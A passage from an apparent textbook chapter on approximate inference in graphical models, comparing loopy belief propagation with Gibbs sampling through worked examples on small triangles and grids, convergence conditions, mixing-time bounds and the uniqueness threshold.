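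Each of the two stable fixed points, though wrong about the whole distribution, describes half of it fairly well. All-plus and all-minus together hold 93% of the probability, and among the assignments with a plus majority, a given field is plus with probability 0.983. Mooij and Kappen (2005), in *On the properties of the Bethe approximation and loopy belief propagation on binary networks*, prove that for attractive links (those that favour agreement) without evidence, the spectral test gives the exact point where the flat fixed point becomes unstable. For the five fields this is an agreement weight of 2. At the same point the flat solution stops being a minimum of the Bethe free energy, which is a small-scale version of a phase transition in physics. Frederic Koehler later proved that in attractive models whose evidence all points the same way, messages that start fully in that direction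 reach the lowest minimum of the Bethe free energy.

If the links are reversed, so that disagreement has weight 3 and agreement has weight 1, the true marginals are still 0.5, but a lean of size ε in all the messages becomes −1.5ε after one round and 2.25ε after two. Each variable leans away from its neighbours, and because all the variables update at once, they all switch direction together. The beliefs end up alternating between 0.979 and 0.021 forever.

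Damping fixes this by mixing each newly computed message with its old value. With an even mix, a lean of ε becomes 0.5ε − 0.75ε = −0.25ε, and the messages settle at the correct answer. Any mix with more than a fifth of the old value works here. Mooij and Kappen found that updating the messages one after another also helps, since each update can then use messages that have already changed.

Graphs that mix attractive and repulsive links are harder. On a random graph of 50 variables with an average of four neighbours each, Mooij and Kappen found that neither damping nor a different order of updates helped much once the flat fixed point became unstable. A fixed point is stable when the eigenvalues that govern small disturbances lie inside the unit circle of the complex plane. Damping moves every eigenvalue along a straight line towards 1, which can bring a value like −1.5 into the circle but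 not one whose real part exceeds 1. With mixed links the eigenvalues spread in all directions, so damping cannot bring all of them inside.

### Decoding, where the loops do little harm

Loopy belief propagation has had its main practical success in decoding error-correcting codes, where it needs no training because the code fixes all the factors. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes, which come close to the Shannon limit, the highest rate at which any code can send data reliably over a given noisy channel. Coding theorists later recognised the turbo decoder as belief propagation on a graph with loops. The same algorithm decodes Gallager's parity-check codes of 1962.

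Suppose a Gallager code has each bit in three checks and six bits in each check. One bit was sent as 0, but noise has left it with only a 0.30 probability of being 0, while the other bits in its checks each have a 0.90 probability of being 0. For each of those other bits, the probability of 0 minus the probability of 1 is 0.8. Each check multiplies these differences for its other five bits, which gives 0.8⁵ = 0.33, or odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of 0. The three checks together outweigh the received signal, and the bit's belief in 0 rises to 0.77 after one round.

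This round is exact if the fifteen other bits are all distinct, and the next is exact if the 165 bits within two steps are all distinct. In a random code of a million bits, those 165 are distinct for about 99% of bits. A longer code keeps more rounds free of loops, and evidence that returns after many steps has weakened at every check it crossed. It weakens less as bits near certainty, so a decoder's beliefs can be badly overconfident, but the decoder only has to put each bit on the right side of 1/2. It can also check its result, because a valid codeword satisfies every parity check.

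Long loops cannot be the whole explanation. Murphy and colleagues point out that turbo codes decode well despite having many short loops, and in 1999 they thought this performance still lacked a theoretical explanation.

### Diagnosis, where the outcome depends on the numbers

Murphy and colleagues tested whether decoding was a special case by comparing loopy beliefs with exact marginals on four Bayesian networks. Two were synthetic. One was a layered pyramid like those used in image analysis, with random probability tables, and the other was a small two-layer network of diseases and symptoms with random links. The third, ALARM, is a network for monitoring patients in intensive care. The fourth, QMR-DT, links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings. They tested QMR-DT on four cases with fewer than 20 positive findings, because exact answers were available for those.

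On the first three networks the messages converged every time, after an average of 10.2, 8.65 and 14.55 rounds respectively, and the beliefs correlated closely with the exact marginals. On QMR-DT the messages converged in none of the four cases. Nearly every belief flipped between two very different values, and the true marginal did not always lie between them.

The team then looked for the cause of the oscillation. In QMR-DT the prior probability of a disease is typically about one in a thousand, whereas the synthetic networks drew their priors uniformly between 0 and 1. When the team gave the small disease network low priors, it oscillated too. When they gave QMR-DT random priors between 0 and 1, leaving the graph and everything else unchanged, it converged in all four cases with accurate beliefs. They also tested whether evidence that was very unlikely under the model could be the cause,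 by giving the pyramid unlikely evidence. It still converged in 98 of 100 runs, and in all 100 under a looser threshold.

Averaging the two alternating values gave poor estimates. Damping, with a weight of 0.1 on the old messages, made three of the four QMR-DT cases converge, but several of the resulting beliefs were far from the correct values. Heskes reports that other simulations also found better approximations where plain belief propagation converges, though without a convincing theoretical reason. Murphy and colleagues suggest using convergence as a test of accuracy, since oscillation appears within a few rounds. This is only a rule of thumb, because belief propagation converges on the five attractive fields and still gives wrong beliefs.

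### Gaussian models: right means, wrong variances

When the variables are jointly Gaussian, loops cause a more predictable error. Weiss and Freeman (1999), in *Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology*, showed that if the messages converge, the means are exact on any graph, but the variances generally are not.

A Gaussian triangle shows the difference. Let the density be proportional to exp(−½(x1² + x2² + x3²) + 0.3(x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3) + 2x1), where the last term is evidence about x1. The true means are 2.69, 1.15 and 1.15, and belief propagation reproduces them exactly. The true variance of each variable is 1.35, but belief propagation gives 1.25, so it understates the uncertainty.

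The computation tree explains why the means are right but the variances are not. In a model like this one, a variable's mean adds up contributions from every walk along the links from a piece of evidence to that variable, with a factor of 0.3 for each link crossed. The tree contains every such walk once, because it has a copy of the evidence at the end of each. A variable's variance adds up contributions from the walks that start and end at that variable. In the tree, a walk from x1 round the triangle ends at a different copy of x1, so its contribution to the variance is lost.

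The method therefore works unchanged in programs that need only a best estimate, such as a solver for a large system of linear equations, but not in programs that rely on the error bars.

### Repairs and their prices

Damping requires only extra rounds. It removes oscillations caused by steps that are too large, but it leaves every fixed point where it was, since a message that equals its own update also equals any mix of the two, so it can't correct a wrong one. Heskes's double-loop algorithm always converges to a local minimum of the Bethe free energy. It repeatedly minimizes a convex function that lies above the free energy and touches it at the current point. The algorithm is slower than belief propagation, and where plain updates fail, the minimum it finds tends to be a poor approximation.

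Reweighted methods change the Bethe free energy. In the version by Martin Wainwright, Tommi Jaakkola and Alan Willsky, each link gets a weight equal to its frequency in a collection of spanning trees (trees that connect all the variables using only the graph's own links). The new function is convex, so it has a single minimum, and it gives an upper bound on ln Z. In the triangle, each link is in two of the three possible trees, and a weight of 2/3 gives beliefs of 0.789, 0.685 and 0.685. These are closer to the true values than the ordinary beliefs and err on the side of caution. On the five attractive fields, the method gives the correct belief of 0.5 because the function has a single minimum and the problem is symmetric between plus and minus. However, users have to choose the weights and may still need damping to reach the minimum. A convex function also cannot represent the two separate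 halves that the five fields have.

Region-based methods, also called generalised belief propagation, pass messages between overlapping groups of variables and do exact sums within each group. Merging the triangle's three links into one factor was the simplest case. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the groups, and the user has to choose the groups.

Loop corrections keep the groups small and estimate the dependence that belief propagation ignores. When x1 is removed from the triangle, along with its trap and links, the two remaining fields still agree with probability 3/4, but belief propagation treats them as independent when it computes x1's belief. Putting x1 back with their actual joint table gives weights of 144 and 36, so x1's belief is exactly 0.80. In a larger graph, this remaining dependence has to be estimated by extra runs of belief propagation with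 the neighbours held at chosen values. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neighbours unless only pairs are considered. *Understanding and Improving Belief Propagation* (Mooij, 2008) develops the approach from earlier work by Montanari and Rizzo and tests it on random graphs, ALARM and other medical networks.

The extended-neighbourhood method of Yang and colleagues chooses the groups automatically. For each variable, it collects everything on short loops through that variable, then does the same around each factor it has collected, until nothing new appears. It sums exactly within these neighbourhoods and passes messages between them. The method looks for loops of up to r + 2 edges in the factor graph, where r is a setting. If r + 2 is at least the length of the longest loop in the graph, the messages converge in at most as many rounds as there are variables,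 and the marginals are exact. For the triangle, whose only loop has six edges, r = 4 is enough, and each variable's neighbourhood is then the whole model.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian models of four electricity grids, estimating the voltage angle at every bus, or connection point. Plain belief propagation converged only on the smallest grid, with 14 buses, where its means were accurate and its variances less so. On the others, it had not converged after 300 rounds. The new method was exact from r = 8 on the grids with 14 and 118 buses, and from r = 10 on the grid with 300. On the largest grid, with 1,354 buses, its errors kept falling as r increased, but it was still not exact at r = 14, the highest setting they tried.

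They also put binary variables on the two smaller grids, with links that favoured agreement by about 7.4 to 1 and random evidence. The average error in the marginals fell to rounding error at r = 8 on both the 14-bus grid, where it was about 0.1 at r = 0, and the 118-bus grid. Plain belief propagation was less accurate at every setting but took the least computing time. A hand-made region graph with groups of up to eleven variables was also exact on the 14-bus grid, while one with groups of up to eight left an error of about 0.0001. Designing such groups for 118 buses proved impractical.

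The binary results cover only graphs on which exact inference was already feasible, because Yang and colleagues measured the errors against marginals from the junction tree algorithm, a form of variable elimination that computes all the marginals together. They left out the larger grids because the sums within the neighbourhoods grow exponentially with the number of variables, and they suggest replacing those sums with random sampling in future work.

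## Gibbs sampling

On the triangle of fields, belief propagation settles at 0.731 for x2, but the true marginal is 0.70. Gibbs sampling also reads one neighbourhood at a time, but it stores a complete assignment instead of messages and changes it at random, one variable per step. Over a long run, the fraction of steps in which a variable is plus approaches its true marginal, whether or not the graph has loops. Geman and Geman (1984), in *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images*, named the method after the Gibbs distributions of statistical physics and noted that it was a version of the Metropolis algorithm, which physicists had used since 1953 to simulate large systems of molecules.

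### Redrawing one variable

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Give every variable a starting value. Observed variables get their observed values and keep them.
2. Pick one of the other variables.
3. Compute its full conditional, the distribution of that variable given the current values of all the others, and replace its value with a random draw from it.
4. Record the assignment and return to step 2.

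Computing a full conditional takes very little work. Suppose x1 and x3 in the triangle are both plus. The assignment is then either all plus, with weight 108, or plus, minus, plus, with weight 12, so x2 is plus with probability 108/120 = 0.9. The partition function, 180, would divide both weights, so it cancels, as do the trap's weight of 4 and the x1–x3 link's weight of 3, which appear in both products. Only the two links that touch x2 remain, and they contribute 3·3 if x2 is plus and 1·1 if it is minus. In general, the probability of each value is the product of the factors attached to the variable, divided by the sum of that product over all the variable's values.

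| Neighbours | x2 is plus | x1 is plus |
|---|---|---|
| Both plus | 9/10 = 0.9 | 36/37 = 0.973 |
| One plus, one minus | 3/6 = 0.5 | 12/15 = 0.8 |
| Both minus | 1/10 = 0.1 | 4/13 = 0.308 |

The column for x2 also applies to x3. To make a draw, a program generates a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses plus if the number is below the probability in the table. Here are two sweeps through the triangle, starting from all-minus:

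| Redraw | Variable | Probability of plus | Random number | New assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | 0.308 | 0.21 | + − − |
| 2 | x2 | 0.5 | 0.64 | + − − |
| 3 | x3 | 0.5 | 0.37 | + − + |
| 4 | x1 | 0.8 | 0.55 | + − + |
| 5 | x2 | 0.9 | 0.72 | + + + |
| 6 | x3 | 0.9 | 0.08 | + + + |

In these six assignments, x1 is plus every time, x2 twice and x3 four times, so the estimated probabilities of plus are 1, 0.33 and 0.67. The true marginals are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.70, and six redraws are far too few to estimate them accurately.

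### From samples to marginals

If n samples are independent, the standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For x2, with p = 0.70, this is 0.046 after 100 samples and 0.0046 after 10,000, so each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as many samples. With about 850 independent samples, the gap between the true 0.70 and belief propagation's 0.731 equals two standard errors.

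Successive assignments in a run are not independent, because each redraw changes at most one variable. The n in the formula must therefore be the effective number of samples, which is the number of assignments divided by 1 + 2(r1 + r2 + …). Here r1 is the correlation between a value and the value one sweep later, r2 is the correlation two sweeps later, and so on. For x2 in the triangle, these correlations are 0.44, 0.26 and 0.15, and then shrink by a little under half each time. The divisor is about 3.1, so matching those 850 independent samples takes roughly 2,600 sweeps.

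A program can get a more accurate estimate from the same number of sweeps by averaging the probabilities it computed instead of the values it drew. For example, when both of x2's neighbours are plus, it records 0.9 for x2 whether it drew plus or minus. With independent samples, this reduces the variance of each record for x2 from 0.21 to 0.093 without biasing the average.

### Why the samples come from the right distribution

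Each step of Gibbs sampling leaves the target distribution p unchanged. Suppose the current assignment is drawn from p. Redrawing x_i doesn't change the other variables, x_rest, so their distribution is still p(x_rest). The new value of x_i is drawn from p(x_i | x_rest), so the new assignment has probability p(x_rest)·p(x_i | x_rest) = p(x). This holds for every variable, so any sequence of redraws also preserves p, provided that the choice of variable doesn't depend on the current values.

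This shows that a run whose state already has the target distribution keeps it. A run that starts elsewhere must also lose its dependence on the start. In the triangle, a sweep in the order x1, x2, x3 sets x1 to plus with probability at least 4/13, whatever the current assignment. If x1 is set to plus, x2 becomes plus with probability at least 1/2, and if both are plus, x3 becomes plus with probability 0.9. Each sweep therefore has at least a 13.8% chance of ending at all-plus, after which the starting point no longer matters. After 31 sweeps, the start can shift the probability of any event by less than 0.01.

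Geman and Geman proved more generally that if every assignment has positive probability and the run keeps returning to every variable, its distribution approaches the target from any start. Convergence can fail without positivity. For example, if disagreeing fields in the triangle had weight 0 instead of 1, a run that began at all-plus could never change any field, although all-minus would have probability 1/5.

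The guarantee doesn't limit the running time, so it doesn't conflict with Dagum and Luby's theorem. Belief propagation's messages often reach a fixed point, so a program can detect when to stop, but the answer may be wrong. Gibbs sampling is right in the limit, but its state is a single random assignment that keeps changing, and that assignment doesn't show whether the limit is near. The samples also give no direct estimate of Z, which belief propagation computes exactly on a tree.

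### Mixing time and Dobrushin's condition

The distance between a run and its target is usually measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The mixing time is the number of steps needed to bring this distance to at most 1/4 from the worst starting assignment. The choice of 1/4 is conventional and hardly matters, because each further mixing time at least halves the distance, bringing it below 1/1000 after ten mixing times.

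For the triangle, we can compute the probabilities of all eight assignments after each step. If we start at all-minus and redraw a randomly chosen variable at each step, the distance is 0.27 after 13 redraws and 0.24 after 14, so the mixing time is 14. Larger models have too many assignments for this calculation, so we have to bound the mixing time using the full conditionals.

Roland Dobrushin's condition supplies one. The influence of one variable on another is the largest shift in the other's full conditional that changing the first variable alone can cause. In the triangle, changing either x1 or x3 moves the probability that x2 is plus by 0.4, so the influences on x2 sum to 0.8. Each neighbour has a larger influence on x1, 0.49, because x1's probability of plus drops from 0.8 to 0.308 when its only plus neighbour turns minus. The influences on x1 sum to 0.98. Dobrushin's condition requires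 every variable's sum to be below 1, and the triangle satisfies it.

The argument for why this works resembles the one for the convergence of belief propagation. Suppose two runs start from different assignments, and each step redraws the same variable in both, using random numbers chosen so that the new values match as often as possible. The chance that the new values differ is at most the sum, over the neighbours, of each neighbour's influence times the chance that the runs disagree there. If the influences on each variable add up to at most α, each sweep multiplies the largest chance of disagreement by at most α. Once the two runs agree everywhere, their starting assignments no longer affect them.

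Dyer, Goldberg and Jerrum (2008), in *Matrix Norms and Rapid Mixing for Spin Systems*, turn this into a bound. With n variables and random choices, the distance is below ε after n/(1 − α)·ln(n/ε) redraws. For the triangle, α = 0.985 gives 485 redraws, far above the actual 14. They prove that the same formula holds if α is instead the largest total influence that any variable has on the others. In the triangle that is 0.89, which lowers the bound to 69.

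For a model with a million variables and α = 0.5, the bound for ε = 1/4 is about 30 million redraws, or 30 per variable, although the model has 2^1,000,000 assignments. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, like the convergence tests for belief propagation. On large graphs, mixing can stay fast up to a threshold well beyond it.

### Strong links and slow mixing

Raising the weight for agreement from 3 to 99 leaves the triangle's graph unchanged but makes the sampler nearly useless. All-plus now has probability 0.80, all-minus has 0.20, and the other six assignments together have 0.0003. If x1 and x3 agree, the odds are 99·99 to 1 that x2 will match them, so it takes the opposite value with probability 1 in 9,802. To get from all-plus to all-minus, the sampler has to pass through some of those six assignments, which it almost never visits.

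A run that sweeps in the order x1, x2, x3 takes about 8,600 sweeps on average to go from all-plus to all-minus, and about 2,200 to go back. Because of this 4-to-1 ratio, the run would eventually give all-plus four times the probability of all-minus. With random choices of variable, the mixing time is at least 3,900 redraws, because until then a run started at all-minus has more than a 45% chance of never having left, while that assignment has a probability of only 20% under the target. Dobrushin's condition also fails, because the influences on x1 add up to 1.6.

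Without the trap, every sum of influences would be 0.9998 and the condition would hold, but the bound would be about 36,500 redraws. The bound is inversely proportional to how far the sum is below 1.

A run of 1,000 sweeps from all-plus has about an 89% chance of never reaching all-minus. In that case, the estimated probability would be nearly 1 for all three fields, with a tiny apparent error, when the true value is 0.80. Programs usually discard the first part of a run, called the burn-in, because early samples may be far from the target (see the textbook section *Stochastic Simulation*). Burn-in removes the effect of a bad start only if it is longer than the mixing time, which the user rarely knows.

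A common check is to start several runs and compare them. The statistic R-hat compares the variation between runs with the variation within each, and a value near 1 means the runs look alike. After 1,000 sweeps on this triangle, four runs that all start at all-plus would look alike but all be wrong about 63% of the time. Starting them from widely different assignments is much more likely to expose the problem, but it requires some idea of which assignments are probable. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) acknowledge that they set their burn-in heuristically instead of using R-hat or plots of the runs.

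Geman and Geman wanted the most probable image, not marginals, so they used simulated annealing, which divides the energy by a temperature T and slowly lowers T. Dividing the energy by T raises every weight to the power 1/T. A weight of 3 becomes 9 at T = 0.5 and about 97 at T = 0.24. Lowering T therefore strengthens the links, which leads to the same problem of slow mixing.

Geman and Geman proved that if the temperature T falls slowly enough, in proportion to 1/log t after t redraws, the probability that the run ends at a most probable image approaches 1. For 20,000 variables, this schedule would take e^40,000 redraws to reach T = 0.5. In practice they reached that temperature in 300 to 1,000 sweeps and obtained good restorations of images of up to 128 × 128 pixels, but they had no proof that such a fast schedule works.

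### Order, blocks and parallel updates

The proof of correctness holds for any order of redraws that doesn't depend on the current values, so the choice among these orders affects only the speed. Starting from all-minus in the ordinary triangle, nine redraws in the fixed order x1, x2, x3 bring the distance to 0.17. Random choices need 14 redraws to get below 0.25, partly because they often pick the same variable twice in a row. Dyer and colleagues note that experimenters often use fixed orders, although most proofs concern random ones. They show that conditions like Dobrushin's guarantee fast mixing for both. When the influences are symmetric and barely satisfy the condition, their best bound on the number of redraws is about half as large for fixed sweeps as for random choices, but they regard this as only weak evidence that sweeping is faster.

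Block Gibbs sampling redraws several variables together, which helps when a few variables are strongly tied to one another. Suppose the link x2–x3 has weight 99 but the links to x1 still have weight 3. If x1 is plus and the other two are minus, redrawing x2 alone changes it with probability 1/34. The four joint settings of x2 and x3 have weights 891, 3, 3 and 99, so redrawing them as a pair moves both to plus with probability 0.89. When all three links have weight 99, redrawing pairs doesn't help, because the redrawn pair almost always matches the variable left out. The block would have to contain all three variables, which means sampling directly from the full table.

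Large blocks need large tables, but belief propagation avoids the table if the block has no loops. On the three-variable chain, the messages towards x3 give a probability of 0.575 that it is plus. If x3 is drawn as plus, combining the stored message (13, 7) with the link gives odds of 39 to 7 that x2 is plus. If x2 is also drawn as plus, the odds that x1 is plus are 12 to 1. One sweep of messages and one sweep of draws thus give an exact sample of the whole chain. On a graph with loops, one can hold a few variables fixed so that the rest form a tree, redraw the tree in this way, and then redraw the fixed variables.

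Redrawing all the variables at once from their old values, as parallel belief propagation does with its messages, changes the distribution that the sampler settles on. Take two fields joined by a link of weight 3 and no trap, so that they agree with probability 3/4. In a parallel step, the new x1 depends only on the old x2, and the new x2 only on the old x1. The history therefore splits into two strands that never affect each other, so in the long run the two fields are independent and agree only half the time. On the triangle, parallel redraws settle on marginals of 0.843 for x1 and 0.729 for the others, and all three fields agree with probability 0.57 instead of the true 0.75.

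Variables that share no factor can safely be redrawn at the same time, because neither update depends on the other variable's value. On a grid where each pixel is linked to the four next to it, a program can colour the pixels like a chessboard, then redraw all the black ones at once, followed by all the white ones. The triangle would need three colours, so its variables would still have to be redrawn one at a time. Geman and Geman estimated that a simple processor for each pixel could make sampling at least 10,000 times faster than on their single machine. Their convergence theorem, however, covers runs in which only one variable changes at a time.

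### Conditionals that don't belong to one distribution

So far the full conditionals have come from the model's factors, so they all belong to the same joint distribution. One can also learn each conditional separately from data, for instance by training one classifier per variable to predict it from all the others. *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization* (Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues, 2000, online 2013) calls such a collection a dependency network. The paper uses a decision tree for each variable and tests the method on predicting which television programmes people watched and which web pages they visited. The method was almost as accurate as a Bayesian network and took less computation.

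Learning the conditionals separately is convenient, but they may be incompatible, meaning that no single joint distribution has all of them. Suppose that a classifier for x1 gives it a probability of 0.75 of agreeing with x2, while a classifier for x2 gives it a probability of 0.9 of agreeing with x1. Comparing two routes from both-minus to both-plus shows that these conditionals are incompatible. Changing x1 first multiplies the odds 1/3 and 9, which gives 3, while changing x2 first multiplies 1/9 and 3, which gives 1/3. In a joint distribution, both products would equal the probability of both-plus divided by that of both-minus, so they would match. Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, use this comparison to test conditionals supplied by language models.

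Gibbs sampling still converges with such conditionals if each gives positive probability to every value. Heckerman and colleagues proved that sweeping through the variables in a fixed order then leads to a unique distribution from any starting assignment. As with the triangle, this is because one sweep can reach any assignment from any other. If the conditionals are compatible, that distribution is the joint distribution they share. If they aren't, the distribution at the end of a sweep matches the conditional of the variable redrawn last, but generally not those of the others. Computing it exactly requires solving for an eigenvector with one entry for every assignment.

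The compromise also depends on the schedule. In the two-field example, the fields agree with probability 0.75 just after a redraw of x1 and 0.9 just after a redraw of x2. If each step redraws a field picked at random, they agree with probability 0.825. Gelman's *Iterative imputation and incoherent Gibbs sampling* gives a version with normal distributions, where x always comes from a standard normal and y from a normal centred on x. The two are independent just after x changes and have a correlation of 0.71 just after y changes.

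Kuo and Wang show that update orders that are rotations of each other, such as x1, x2, x3 and x2, x3, x1, give the same marginal for each single variable. The marginals match because these orders repeat the same cycle of redraws and differ only in where a sweep ends, and a variable keeps its value between its own redraws. The order x1, x3, x2 is a different cycle and can give different marginals.

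Gelman, writing about filling in missing survey data, considers the incoherence more a theoretical oddity than a practical problem, because all the conditionals come from the same dataset and should nearly agree. Heckerman and colleagues cite an argument by Reimar Hofmann that small errors in positive conditionals cause only small errors in the joint distribution. They also found that dependency networks and Bayesian networks gave similar joint distributions on real datasets.

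However, when mixing is slow, even a small error can change the long-run distribution a lot. In the triangle with links of weight 99, suppose we change only the probability that x2 turns minus when both its neighbours are plus, from 1 in 9,802 to 11 in 9,802, an error of about 0.001. The run then leaves all-plus much more often but returns from all-minus at the same rate. With sweeps in the order x1, x2, x3, the long-run probability of all-plus falls from 0.80 to about 0.40.

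## Where both methods work, where one fails, and where both must

Belief propagation makes errors when evidence travels around a loop back to its source, and Gibbs sampling makes errors when a run still depends on its starting assignment. Both problems get worse the further influence travels. If one variable's influence on another fades quickly with their distance in the graph, a property called correlation decay, evidence returning around a long loop is too weak to cause much error, and a Gibbs run soon stops depending on where it started.

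### Fading against branching

In a chain with links of weight 3, a variable's influence halves at every link, and only two variables lie at each distance from it. In a branching graph, the number of variables grows with distance while the influence on each one shrinks, so the total influence can grow or shrink depending on which change is faster.

In an infinite tree where every variable has three neighbours and there is no evidence, each variable has 3·2^(ℓ−1) others at distance ℓ. Changing the variable from minus to plus raises the probability of plus at each of them by c^ℓ, where c = (w − 1)/(w + 1) for links of weight w. The table gives the total of these influences. Its last two columns give the probability that the variable is plus when all the variables at distance 10 or 100 from it are held at plus.

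| Link weight | Total influence at distance ℓ | Held at distance 10 | Held at distance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 × 0.67^ℓ | 0.511 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.5 × 1.2^ℓ | 0.948 | 0.947 |

The influence of the distant variables fades to nothing with weight 2 but persists at any distance with weight 4. With weight 4, holding them at minus instead would give 0.053. The border between the two cases is the weight at which the number of onward neighbours times c equals 1. Mooij and Kappen used the same product to test belief propagation for convergence. For attractive links and k neighbours per variable, the border weight is k/(k − 2), which is 3 for three neighbours and 2 for four.

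Physicists call this border the uniqueness threshold. An infinite tree has no finite Z, so they define its joint distributions through the conditionals. A distribution is a Gibbs measure if it agrees with the factors on every finite part of the tree, given the values around that part. Below the threshold there is exactly one Gibbs measure. Above it, setting the distant variables to plus or to minus gives two different Gibbs measures with the same local conditionals. Extreme Gibbs measures like these are called phases.

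### Uniqueness and the messages

Loopy belief propagation computes exact marginals on the computation tree, with its initial messages acting as evidence at the leaves. *Loopy Belief Propagation and Gibbs Measures* (Tatikonda and Jordan, 2002, online 2013) uses this to prove that if the infinite computation tree has a unique Gibbs measure, the messages converge to the same values from any start. Each round moves the leaves one level further from the root, and when the Gibbs measure is unique, their influence on the root vanishes as they get further away.

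Messages that never settle therefore indicate several phases. For example, the beliefs of the five fields with repulsive links alternate between 0.979 and 0.021. Their computation tree has one phase with mostly plus on the even levels and another with mostly plus on the odd levels, and every round moves the leaves from even to odd or back. Messages can still settle when there are several phases, as they do for the five attractive fields, which have two.

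The paper also gives a test that a program can run on the original graph. If the sum of ln w over each variable's links is below 2 for every variable, the messages converge. With three neighbours, this guarantees convergence for weights up to 1.95, well short of the true border of 3. The triangle's total is 2.20, so it fails this test, although Mooij and Kappen's condition shows that its messages converge.

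If the computation tree has a unique Gibbs measure, belief propagation converges, but its beliefs may still be wrong. The triangle's computation tree is a chain, which has a unique Gibbs measure at any positive weights, yet belief propagation settles at 0.847 instead of the correct 0.80. The graph must also have few short loops for the beliefs to be accurate, because the computation tree matches the graph only within about half the length of the shortest loop.

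### Fast mixing up to the threshold

Most of the sharp results on mixing concern the hard-core model. In this model, each variable is either in or out, two linked variables cannot both be in, and an assignment with s variables in has weight λ^s. When λ = 1, Z is the number of independent sets, which are sets of variables with no links between them.

The threshold follows from the sum-product updates. On a tree where every variable has d neighbours, let a message be the odds R that a variable is in, ignoring the neighbour that receives it. If all incoming messages are equal, the next one is λ/(1 + R)^(d−1). A small percentage change in R changes the next message by (d − 1)·R/(1 + R) times as much in the opposite direction. At the fixed point this factor reaches 1 when R = 1/(d − 2), which corresponds to

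λc(d) = (d − 1)^(d−1)/(d − 2)^d

The threshold for λ is 4 for d = 3, 1.05 for d = 5 and 0.76 for d = 6. Above it, the messages alternate between two values, which are 3.73 and 0.27 for d = 3 and λ = 6. In that case, a variable is in with probability 0.746 if the distant variables fixed as in are an even number of links away, and 0.054 if they are an odd number away.

In 2006 Dror Weitz found a deterministic algorithm that approximates Z below the threshold in polynomial time for any fixed d. In 2020 Anari, Liu and Oveis Gharan proved in *Spectral Independence in High-Dimensional Expanders and Applications to the Hardcore Model* that Gibbs sampling is also fast throughout that range, which had been an open question. They use a matrix whose entry for variables i and j is the change in j's probability of being in when i goes from out to in. Unlike in Dobrushin's influences, the other variables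 are free to vary, so each entry includes the effects along every route from i to j. A distribution is spectrally independent if the matrix's largest eigenvalue stays below a constant, even after some variables have been fixed in any possible way.

If η(i) is the largest such eigenvalue after fixing i of the n variables, their theorem bounds the spectral gap, the share of the slowest-fading error that each redraw removes:

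gap ≥ (1/n) × the product of (1 − η(i)/(n − i − 1)) for i = 0 to n − 2

For the triangle without its trap, each influence is 2/3, so η(0) is 4/3. Fixing one variable leaves a pair with influence 0.4. The bound is then 1/3 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 1/15, which in this case equals the gap. With links of weight 99, the bound is 1/14,703, which also equals the gap. In the worst case, two opposite assignments each have probability 1/2, so η(0) is n − 1 and the bound is zero.

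If every η(i) is below a constant η, the gap shrinks no faster than about n^−(1+η), so mixing takes polynomial time, but the exponent can be very large. *Rapid Mixing of Glauber Dynamics up to Uniqueness via Contraction* (Chen, Liu and Vigoda, 2020) improved the original exponent, but its bound was still n^(2+32/δ) for λ a fraction δ below the threshold, which is n^322 at 10% below. Later that year, *Optimal Mixing of Glauber Dynamics* (Chen, Liu and Vigoda, 2020) reduced the bound to a constant times n·log n redraws for any fixed maximum degree d. It also covers binary models with agreement weights strictly between (d − 2)/d and d/(d − 2), whatever the evidence. For d = 3 the upper limit is 3, so the result does not cover a link of weight 3.

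The contraction paper links the two algorithms by showing that if the belief propagation update on trees shrinks differences between messages, measured on a suitable scale, then Gibbs sampling mixes in polynomial time on every graph with the same maximum degree.

*Convergence of MCMC and Loopy BP in the Tree Uniqueness Region* (Efthymiou, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) had already analysed both algorithms on the same hard-core models, below the threshold and with a large enough maximum degree. If the graph has no loops of six links or fewer, Gibbs sampling mixes in about n·log n redraws. If it has no loops of five links or fewer, belief propagation gets within any chosen relative error after a number of rounds that doesn't depend on n. After a short burn-in, the neighbourhoods in the sampler's assignment also look the way the belief propagation fixed point predicts.

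### Attractive links: slow sampling, fast messages

The two methods perform differently when attractive links are strong. On a 40 × 40 grid, any assignment with half its variables plus has at least 40 disagreeing links. If an agreeing link has weight 9 and a disagreeing link has weight 1, the heaviest such assignment has about 10^−38 times the weight of all-plus. A single-site sampler has to pass through half-plus assignments to get from mostly plus to mostly minus, and at strong coupling there are too few of them to make up for their tiny weights. The expected time to cross grows exponentially with the grid's side length.

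Belief propagation avoids this wait if its messages start fully at plus. When the links are attractive, updates from there can only lower the messages, so they fall to the highest fixed point. Koehler (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Belief Propagation to Global Optima*, proved that this fixed point has the lowest Bethe free energy, provided that no evidence favours minus. After t rounds on a graph with n variables and m links, the error in the estimate of ln Z is at most √(8mn(1 + J)/t), where J is half the logarithm of the largest link weight.

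For a 40 × 40 grid with links of weight 2.16, about 2,200 rounds guarantee an error below 0.1 per variable, and a much larger grid needs hardly any more. Koehler ran a similar grid with strong evidence in one corner and needed far fewer rounds. Messages that started nearly flat took much longer because the corner's evidence had to cross the grid first.

For the five attractive fields, the best Bethe estimate of Z is about half the true value of 127,008. Flat messages give 32,768, and messages that start at plus give 63,886. The better estimate is almost exactly the weight of one phase, since the assignments with a plus majority have a total weight of 63,504. An error of a factor of two hardly matters for ln Z in a large model, but the beliefs are still 0.979 where the true marginals are 0.5.

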